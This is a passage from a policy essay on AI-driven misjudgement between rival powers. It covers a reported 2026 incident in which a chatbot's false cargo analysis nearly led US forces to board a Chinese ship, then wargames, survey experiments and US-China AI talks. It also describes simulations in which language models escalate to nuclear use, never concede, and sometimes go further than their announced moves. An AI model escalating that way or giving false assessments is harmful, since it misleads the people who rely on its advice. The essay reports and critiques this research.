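In September 2026 CNN reported that AI had contributed to a dangerous misjudgement that spring. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

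The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used its answer in the report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's passages on what happened next. CNN did not name its sources.

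| What happened | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel prepared to board it | Two of the four |
| Military planes were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found the chatbot's error | CNN does not say how many sources described this |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

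*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter post, adds two details to CNN's story. The chatbot had combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and the analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. The newsletter campaigns against AI targeting and is a weaker source than the others. If the second detail is true, it may help explain why the error spread, because officers are used to assuming that colleagues have already checked a document in that format.

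Many facts are still missing. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that the incident almost started a war is one person's opinion about a boarding that never happened. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with only a protest.

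The incident is evidence of AI causing misjudgement. It does not show the United States overestimating China's AI, because the mistake was about a ship's cargo and came from an American analyst's own software. Perceived advantage may have contributed indirectly. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, they also said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Hegseth's strategy, issued a few months before, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. But no published account shows that the analyst used a chatbot because of that strategy, or that slower adoption would have prevented the mistake.

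People stopped the operation because they had time to check the evidence behind the report. They would have had much less time if the report had been about a missile, which can arrive in minutes, instead of a cargo ship, which takes days to cross a sea. If the operation had gone ahead, China would have known only that armed Americans had boarded one of its ships. Its leaders could easily have mistaken a chatbot's error for a deliberate move against China, and the American explanation might have sounded like an excuse.

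### Attacking a rival's AI programme

The examples so far have treated peace as involving no loss, but a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may count peace as a loss too. If it puts that loss at 20, with the original losses of 60 for striking first and 100 for being struck, Ellsberg's threshold falls from 60 to 50 percent. If it puts the loss from peace at 50, the threshold falls to 20 percent. At 60 the threshold is zero, so striking would be no worse than peace even if the government were certain that the rival had no plans to attack. A strike meant to avoid this later weakness, rather than an expected attack, is called preventive rather than pre-emptive.

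The debate about preventive attack on AI mostly concerns systems that do not yet exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its owner take control over everyone else. If governments believe that AGI would provide one, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI, even if that belief is wrong. The incentive is stronger if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

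In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country sought dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The argument is modelled on mutual assured destruction. Because every government would expect sabotage, none could expect to succeed, and this would discourage them from trying.

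In a 2025 RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash think that preventive war is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on their work, give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Political leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing might stop it, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless from outside.

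The two positions are closer than they seem, because a country could sabotage a computer network without expecting a war. They mainly disagree about whether sabotage would work and whether it would stay limited. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cyberattack brings the attacker a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-five chance of a war that adds a loss of 100. The expected loss is 25. If the attack is sure to succeed, it makes sense for a government that puts the loss from falling behind at more than 25. If it succeeds only half the time, the loss from falling behind would have to be more than 50. An attack that only delayed the rival by a few months would be even harder to justify.

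Sabotage could also start the kind of crisis it was meant to avoid, because a country that finds intruders in its data centres may fear a larger attack. The risk is greater if the same computers also run military software.

The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain decisive power. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States. Espionage might reduce the pressure to attack, because a country that can steal its rival's advances has less need to destroy them.

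The sabotage argument requires the danger to be clear, which is a serious difficulty. To deter a bid for superintelligence, a government has to know when one is under way. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but they cannot show which model its chips are training or how good that model is. Important advances may also come from better algorithms, which don't change how the building looks.

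A government that plans to sabotage a dangerous AI programme therefore faces the same choice as the operators of Schelling's warning system. It may act too late if it waits for strong evidence, but if it acts on weak evidence, such as a boastful speech or a sudden order for chips, it may attack a programme that was years from success or never aimed at dominance. A government that already overestimates its rival's AI is likely to accept the weaker evidence. Promises of restraint would help only if the other side could check them.

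## What wargames and experiments show

Researchers use surveys, wargames and computer simulations to study how leaders would respond to a rival's AI, because they can't test this in a real nuclear crisis. In some studies, participants say how they would deal with a rival that relies on AI. In others, language models play the leaders, which is much cheaper but reveals little about how governments see each other.

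### Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer would carry it out. An earlier version circulated as *Out of the Loop* (2025).

The argument starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, because the other driver knows that only one of them can still swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine does something similar. Fear of retaliation might stop a person from launching, but a computer will hold back only if somebody has programmed it to.

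In the experiments, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces. In one version people keep control of the launch, while in the other Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order.

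| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Support for attacking despite the threat | Expected chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9% without it | More than 13 points higher with automation |
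| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

The 2023 survey included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later two surveys, which may be why the effect on support for an attack was less certain in the 2024 public survey. In the public surveys, each person read one randomly chosen version, so the differences are good evidence that automation changed people's answers. The members of Parliament read both versions in random order, which provides more information from a small group but also draws attention to the one detail that changed. A nine-point difference among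 117 people is about ten people.

The members of Parliament were more willing to back down when a machine was in charge, even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure how likely an attack was, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to something unprecedented.

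These are the most direct tests of how a rival's AI affects decisions in a crisis, and they found that it made people more cautious. The theory of first-strike pressure concerns AI that could find hidden missiles, whereas a machine that retaliates automatically makes attacking look more dangerous, so the findings don't contradict the theory. Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants that the system was switched on, so nobody had to work out whether Russia was bluffing or whether its software worked.

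The 2023 survey also bears on arms races. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that the automated threat would increase support for military spending, but it did not significantly affect that support or how threatening Russia seemed. This is only weak evidence against a link between a rival's AI and spending, because both groups had just read about an invasion and a nuclear threat and were already alarmed. A rival's AI programme might have more effect on people considering an ordinary peacetime budget.

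### Exercises with human players

Survey participants answer alone and in a few minutes. Players in a wargame can argue with one another and ask for more information, which is closer to how governments decide.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which China has an ambitious programme to develop AGI and an American company asks the US government for help. The players realised they had to judge whether the technical claims implied by China's timetable and those in the company's request were true. They often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and discussed giving AI laboratories sensitive or even classified data. They also debated exactly how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first.

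A government that fears a rival's AI is in much the same position, but the exercise does not show that this fear shaped the players' advice. They might have recommended cheaper energy and more investment even without a Chinese programme, to help American companies. To test this, RAND could give some groups the same request from the company and leave China out of the scenario.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, draws on four runs in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Four runs can show which questions keep coming up but are too few to measure how often a belief about a rival leads to a risky decision.

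In CSIS's game *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces would need. Each side had to divide a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, freight railways and airports.

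Playing against an AI is different from estimating how good China's AI is. To learn whether the Americans played differently because their opponent was software, CSIS could have other groups play against humans who have the same tokens and goals.

George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared human players with an AI version of the US National Security Council in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The AI offered a broad and well-organised range of responses, including some that the human players would have adopted if they had thought of them. But it ignored some questions and only partly answered others. Newer models may well be more reliable, but the exercise shows why a leader impressed by an AI adviser's good ideas might trust it too much.

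### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most discussed simulation of 2026, in which three language models played out 21 nuclear crises with no human players. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

The models led two invented countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology. The other had only 347 warheads but a much larger army. Each turn worked as follows:

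1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it would do, then privately chose what it would actually do.
4. The program revealed both moves at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

A model could choose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each move a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

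At least one side reached what Payne classes as tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). With so few games the exact rate is uncertain, but under the same rules it would probably still be above 75 percent. The category is a little too broad, because it covers every move that scores 450 or more, including threatening to destroy cities and preparing a final strike. Claude's reasoning in one game described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

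No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Average error in predicting the opponent's move | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 85 points | Overestimated aggression by 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 149 points | Overestimated aggression by 55 points |
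| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 97 points | Underestimated aggression by 43 points |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, which is generous given that GPT-5.2's average error is as large as the difference between an initial diplomatic protest (3 points) and all-out conventional war (100 points). The scale is also uneven. Mistaking a nuclear threat for a limited nuclear strike is an error of 100 points, about the same as mistaking a protest for all-out conventional war, so the averages depend heavily on how each model did in the most violent turns.

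Some of the worst errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and, in its reasoning, took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that an opponent who kept "crying wolf" might be hiding a real attack, but it still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 made a different kind of mistake in a game where Claude often went further than it had announced. It attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's reasoning shows that Claude often did it deliberately.

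Gemini's overestimates look like the error that Jervis thought leaders make most often. They are not evidence of target overestimation, because the game has only two countries and every hostile move really is directed at the other player. The game also could not show how one side's military AI affects the other's fears, because Payne's descriptions of the two countries' forces do not include any.

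### How rules and prompts can produce escalation

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, with an extra advantage for using nuclear weapons against conventional forces. Threatening to destroy cities gains little until someone has used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wants such threats to count has a reason to use one. Nuclear combat destroys part of both sides' forces, but the game ends in mutual destruction only if both choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A player could therefore win by launching such a war alone, which a real government could not expect to do.

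The instructions also encourage escalation. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, each model reads that the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate" and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another scenario, the models read that defeat would end their country's independence and that they must consider all options.

Payne treats the models' talk of closing windows of opportunity as support for the theory that rising and declining powers act before the balance shifts. The evidence is that in every game about a change in the balance of power, a model reasoned that "this opportunity may not come again". But Claude's reasoning attributed those words to the scenario it had been given, and a model repeating part of its instructions is poor evidence for a theory of how countries behave.

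Payne reasonably infers that differences between the models matter as well as the rules. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the scenarios with deadlines also included the most frightening stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

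League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results with a game in which AI players could make any move instead of choosing from a list. The players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute.

| What League and Dawson changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the players set their own goals | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
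| They gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons | The players found a way out again, without demonstrations |
| They told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear use |

The second round is the most relevant to perceived advantage. It gave Red a real military advantage, which Blue might have been expected to fear. The crisis still ended peacefully, whereas an instruction to win led to nuclear use.

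League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that so few runs cannot settle the matter. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training data, which contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. Unlike Payne's game, League and Dawson's game had no set goals and let the models choose their moves freely. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered, and they want researchers to run such games many times, changing one thing at a time.

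*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) had already done this with a much simpler task. Chupilkin gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a plan to invade another country and asked it to rate its willingness to go ahead from 0 to 100. He used five scenarios and varied seven facts in each, such as the expected number of deaths, whether the public supported the war and whether the opportunity would soon pass. Each fact had two possible values, which made 128 versions of each scenario. The model answered each version 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers.

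The average rating for willingness to invade was about 35. A high chance of victory raised it by about 23 points and strong public support by about 26, while international condemnation lowered it by almost 10. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for preventive war, had a significant effect in only two of the five scenarios. If leaders behaved like this, overconfidence in their own AI would be more dangerous than fear of falling behind, but there is little reason to assume that they do, since ratings varied so much even between models. Averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a larger difference than any of the seven facts produced in the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also gave lower ratings when victory was more likely.

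An older simulation comes closer to modelling an arms race. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could message the others and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. Rivera and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

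All five models in Rivera and colleagues' simulation escalated to some degree, often suddenly. They tended to enter arms races, building up conventional and nuclear forces, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even in a neutral scenario that began without a conflict. But the instructions described some countries as wanting to change the world order, and Rivera and colleagues warn that such details probably affected the results. The simulation shows that models can start an arms race without being told to. It does not show that overestimating a rival's AI caused the race, because it did not vary what one country believed about another's AI.

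Simulations like these are useful for testing models that armed forces might consult. A model that recommends nuclear use whenever it has a deadline would be a dangerous adviser, and a military should find that out before a crisis. But a model's moves are not evidence of how Chinese or American leaders see each other. Payne's models have no voters or families to protect, and may lack the fear that has helped to restrain leaders since 1945. They also would not make the final decision. AI Frontiers notes that an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a person involved in decisions on nuclear weapons.

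### Which links researchers have tested

| Link in the chain | Closest test with human participants | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A government overestimates a rival's AI | RAND's players had to judge claims about China's progress | How far such judgements are from the truth |
| It overestimates how far that AI is aimed at it | None | The whole link |
| It spends more as a result | The 2023 survey by Schwartz and Horowitz found no significant effect on support for spending | What happens in peacetime, when people are less alarmed |
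| It fields its own AI with less testing | None | The whole link |
| It behaves differently in a crisis | Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation made people somewhat readier to back down | Whether AI that can find missiles makes people readier to strike first |

None of these studies measures whether AI causes target overestimation. To do so, an experiment has to specify what the rival actually plans to do.

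Some participants could supply that truth. Suppose military officers play country A, which has a budget for new systems. They privately record what share of each purchase they intend to use against country B, against country C or for other purposes such as saving staff time. Other officers play country B. They see only what an intelligence service might see, such as contract notices and speeches, and estimate the share A intends to use against B. The experimenters pay them for accurate estimates. Target overestimation is B's estimate minus the share A recorded for use against B.

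To test whether AI causes the error, the experimenters would randomly describe each of A's purchases as either machine learning or an ordinary system that does the same job equally well. Suppose A intends to use 30 percent of each kind against B. If B's players guess 40 percent for the ordinary systems and 55 percent for the AI, they overestimate by 10 and 25 points, so AI adds 15 points to the error. Performance has to be equal because B's players might otherwise be reacting to a better weapon.

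Such an experiment would need more people than most wargames have. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experimenters would need about 100 people playing country B in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect. They would need more if the players worked in teams, because teammates influence one another's guesses.

The same experiment could also test the next links in the chain. B's players could decide how much to spend in response and how long to test their own systems before using them. A's players would then see those decisions and make new purchases, which would show whether one side's mistake leads the other to arm. The experimenters could try the instructions on language models first, but to learn whether people in either military make this mistake about the other, they would need Chinese and American officers as players.

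## Ways to reduce misjudgement between rivals

The misjudgements that drive arms races and crises have different causes, so a measure that corrects one may do nothing about another. A Chinese planner cannot learn from a hotline how often an American targeting program fails, and even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would not show whom the United States intends to use the program against. Most of the evidence that such measures work comes from Cold War navies and nuclear forces, so it applies to military AI only by analogy.

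| Error | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A government thinks a rival's AI is better than it is | Better intelligence on how units use and maintain it | Error rates stay hidden |
| It thinks the rival's AI is aimed at it when it is not | Costly signals and guarantees of intent | An aggressive state can imitate the cheaper ones |
| It hurries because it thinks the rival is hurrying | Shared testing standards | Outsiders can hardly check who follows them |
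| It mistakes an accident for an attack | Hotlines, notification and rules for encounters | Somebody has to answer, and the other side has to believe them |

### Better estimates and shared testing standards

Photographs ended fears of bomber and missile gaps, but they cannot show how often a rival's AI makes errors. Analysts could still learn more about that AI by looking beyond parades and contract notices to evidence such as whether units train with their drones in bad weather or whether officers complain about the drones. They could also give ministers a range of estimates with probabilities. In the earlier example of 100 drones, "probably 20 hits, with a one-in-five chance of 60" is more useful than "up to 60".

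Talks can also be a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think talks on AI safety would give Washington some insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading Congress, but because it is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

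Testing standards are meant to reduce the pressure to field AI systems too early. A military that would prefer to test a system for another six months may not do so if it expects its rival to skip the tests. The closest thing to a common standard is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, train operators not to over-trust it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

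More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not, so it does little about the rivalries in which haste matters most. American policy has also undercut it. The United States led the drafting of the testing language, but Hegseth's 2026 strategy then put speed first and created the Barrier Removal Board. A Chinese officer who compared the two documents would probably see the strategy as the better guide to American intentions.

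### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes confidence-building measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, in the hope of making accidental escalation less likely. They do not limit weapons. The best-known example is slightly stricter because it is a formal agreement between two governments.

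In the 1960s, Soviet and American warships followed each other at close range and sometimes steered across each other's path. On two consecutive days in May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the aircraft carrier *Essex*. At a time of higher tension, either side could have mistaken such an event for the start of an attack. The two navies negotiated, and in May 1972 the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

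Almost everything in the agreement concerns behaviour that a captain can see. Ships must not manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations, and ships on surveillance duty must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution. Each navy gives three to five days' warning of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés, and they meet every year to review the incidents.

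The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require the American or Soviet navy to disclose how many ships it had, why a particular ship was at sea or how well its radar worked. The Soviets wanted the agreement to set fixed safe distances between ships, but the Americans refused, so it leaves the distance to the captain's judgement.

In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, though relations were already improving when the two sides signed it, and no one can know what would have happened without it. It did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ships in February 1988, after the Americans entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. Such an agreement helps when both navies want to avoid a clash, but it is of little use when one of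 them wants to send a political message.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* proposes an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 rules assume that somebody is in command. If a crewed destroyer cuts across another ship's bow, its captain chose to do so. But if an uncrewed boat does it, the other side cannot tell whether an officer gave an order, a programmer wrote a rule with an unexpected result, or the software failed. The proposed agreement is meant to reduce this doubt as well as the number of accidents.

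An agreed rule is easier to apply to drones than to crews, because engineers can install it in every drone with one update, whereas a navy has to teach it to thousands of officers. For example, drones could turn away from any crewed ship that sends an agreed signal. But a rival that knows the rule can exploit it, perhaps by sending the signal from fishing boats to clear an area of drones. The rules would therefore have to be few and simple, and each side would want to suspend them in wartime.

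The reporting procedure could be fairly simple too. Suppose an American surveillance drone loses contact with its operators and starts to circle a Chinese warship.

1. The operators notice that the drone has left its route and tell a duty officer within minutes.
2. The duty officer sends the Chinese side the drone's type and last known position, says whether it carries weapons, and states that nobody ordered the approach.
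3. A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and passes it to the ship.
4. The Americans report when they expect to regain control or when the drone will run out of fuel, and correct this if it changes.
5. Some weeks later they give the cause in general terms, such as a navigation failure after a lost link, and both navies discuss it at their next review.

The Americans would not have to hand over the drone's software, training data or test results, or say what it was looking for. China would not have to reveal whether it had jammed the link, what its sensors had recorded or when its captain would have opened fire. The captain could see nearly everything in the first message anyway. The exception is the statement that nobody ordered the approach, and the message is only worth sending if the captain's superiors might believe that statement.

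A dishonest navy could abuse this by probing Chinese ships on purpose and blaming the software each time. One such message would be hard to disprove, but a series of them would look suspicious. If real malfunctions near Chinese ships happened once a year on average, and independently of each other, the chance of five or more in one year would be only about 0.4 percent. The annual review therefore matters as much as the hotline, because the navies need a record of past incidents to distinguish bad luck or a faulty product from deliberate probing.

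Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, naval attachés passed on information about incidents. That suited collisions that were already over, but a message about a drone that is still circling has to arrive in minutes. Good procedures could also make people careless. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, players responded to safer technology by deploying more powerful versions. Similarly, a military that can explain its accidents to a rival might deploy unreliable drones sooner.

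### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China had channels for naval incidents before they began to discuss AI. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and in 2014 added rules for encounters at sea and in the air. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled meetings under the 1998 agreement. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing withholds communication when it is angry, so a channel may close just when the two sides need it.

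Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first understanding about AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was easy to promise, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement doesn't define control or include any means of checking it. A president who has six minutes to respond to an alarm from a machine-learning system would still count as being in control, as would one who follows a chatbot's advice. So far, the statement has mainly given both governments wording they can repeat and build on.

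In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new round of AI talks. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks excluded export controls on chips, which probably made agreement easier. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (quoted in Lonergan). Four days later China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

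By then Xi had begun a state visit to the United States. When it ended on 25 September, each government published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
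| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most specialists use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than "AI", but Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, so the difference in names may mean nothing. A future American official could still use the narrower definition to argue that an ordinary drone or chatbot was never covered, and a Chinese official could wonder whether the Americans had intended this from the start.

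A news search in early December found no report that the US-China AI talks due in November had taken place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. A week later, Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described them as scheduled for that month. The two governments may have met without announcing it, or they may have delayed the talks.

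Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The November deadline has not yet led to any publicly known procedure that a duty officer could follow.

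Basic questions remain open. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the negotiators ran short of time in September and left the details for November. It asks what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't report. EconoTimes adds that no public statement says who would staff the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted commentary and a weak source, says the two sides also disagree about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

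The threshold for notifying the other side of an AI incident is hard to set, even between friendly states. If it is low, each side gets hundreds of messages about faulty software and stops reading them. A high threshold means officials will spend the first hour arguing over whether an incident qualifies. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026 would probably have gone unreported under either threshold, because the Americans did not know they had an AI incident until just before the boarding and had strong reasons to keep it quiet afterwards.

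The channel may also be run by the wrong officials for a military crisis. Bessent leads the American side of the talks, and the first dialogue took place within a trade negotiation. Sputnik's *美财政部长* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports that Bessent said in November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that a direct channel should let each side warn the other promptly of serious AI incidents. That may work well if a commercial model escapes its developer's control and attacks foreign computers. But a drone circling a warship is a matter for the two navies, and a message that has to pass through a finance ministry may arrive too late. In September the two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and that work could prove more useful for AI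 accidents at sea.

Even a vague agreement may have some value. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but its title implies that the two countries should talk anyway. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and have some idea whether to believe the answer. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable, with mistrust as the main obstacle.

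### Costly signals and guarantees

Rivals learn little from hotlines about what a state would do with a large lead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that the rivals have less reason to launch a preventive attack. A speech will not convince them, because an aggressive government would give the same speech. A costly signal is an action that an aggressive government would be less willing to take, because it is expensive or would hinder later aggression.

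Patell and Guest use a list of four kinds of cost from research on international relations. The examples below are illustrations.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly promises not to use AI to hunt another country's nuclear missiles, and would lose credibility by going back on it |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever happens later | The military scraps a working system for tracking mobile launchers |
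| Installment costs | In stages, whatever happens later | The government pays every year for foreign observers at its exercises |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but it can recover some of the money | The military builds an expensive testing centre that later saves money by preventing accidents |

Unfriendly acts can also be costly signals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, a step that costs American companies sales. A Chinese analyst who follows the logic of costly signals should give the restrictions more weight than a promise to hold talks, which requires almost no sacrifice. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions to test the thaw between the two countries.

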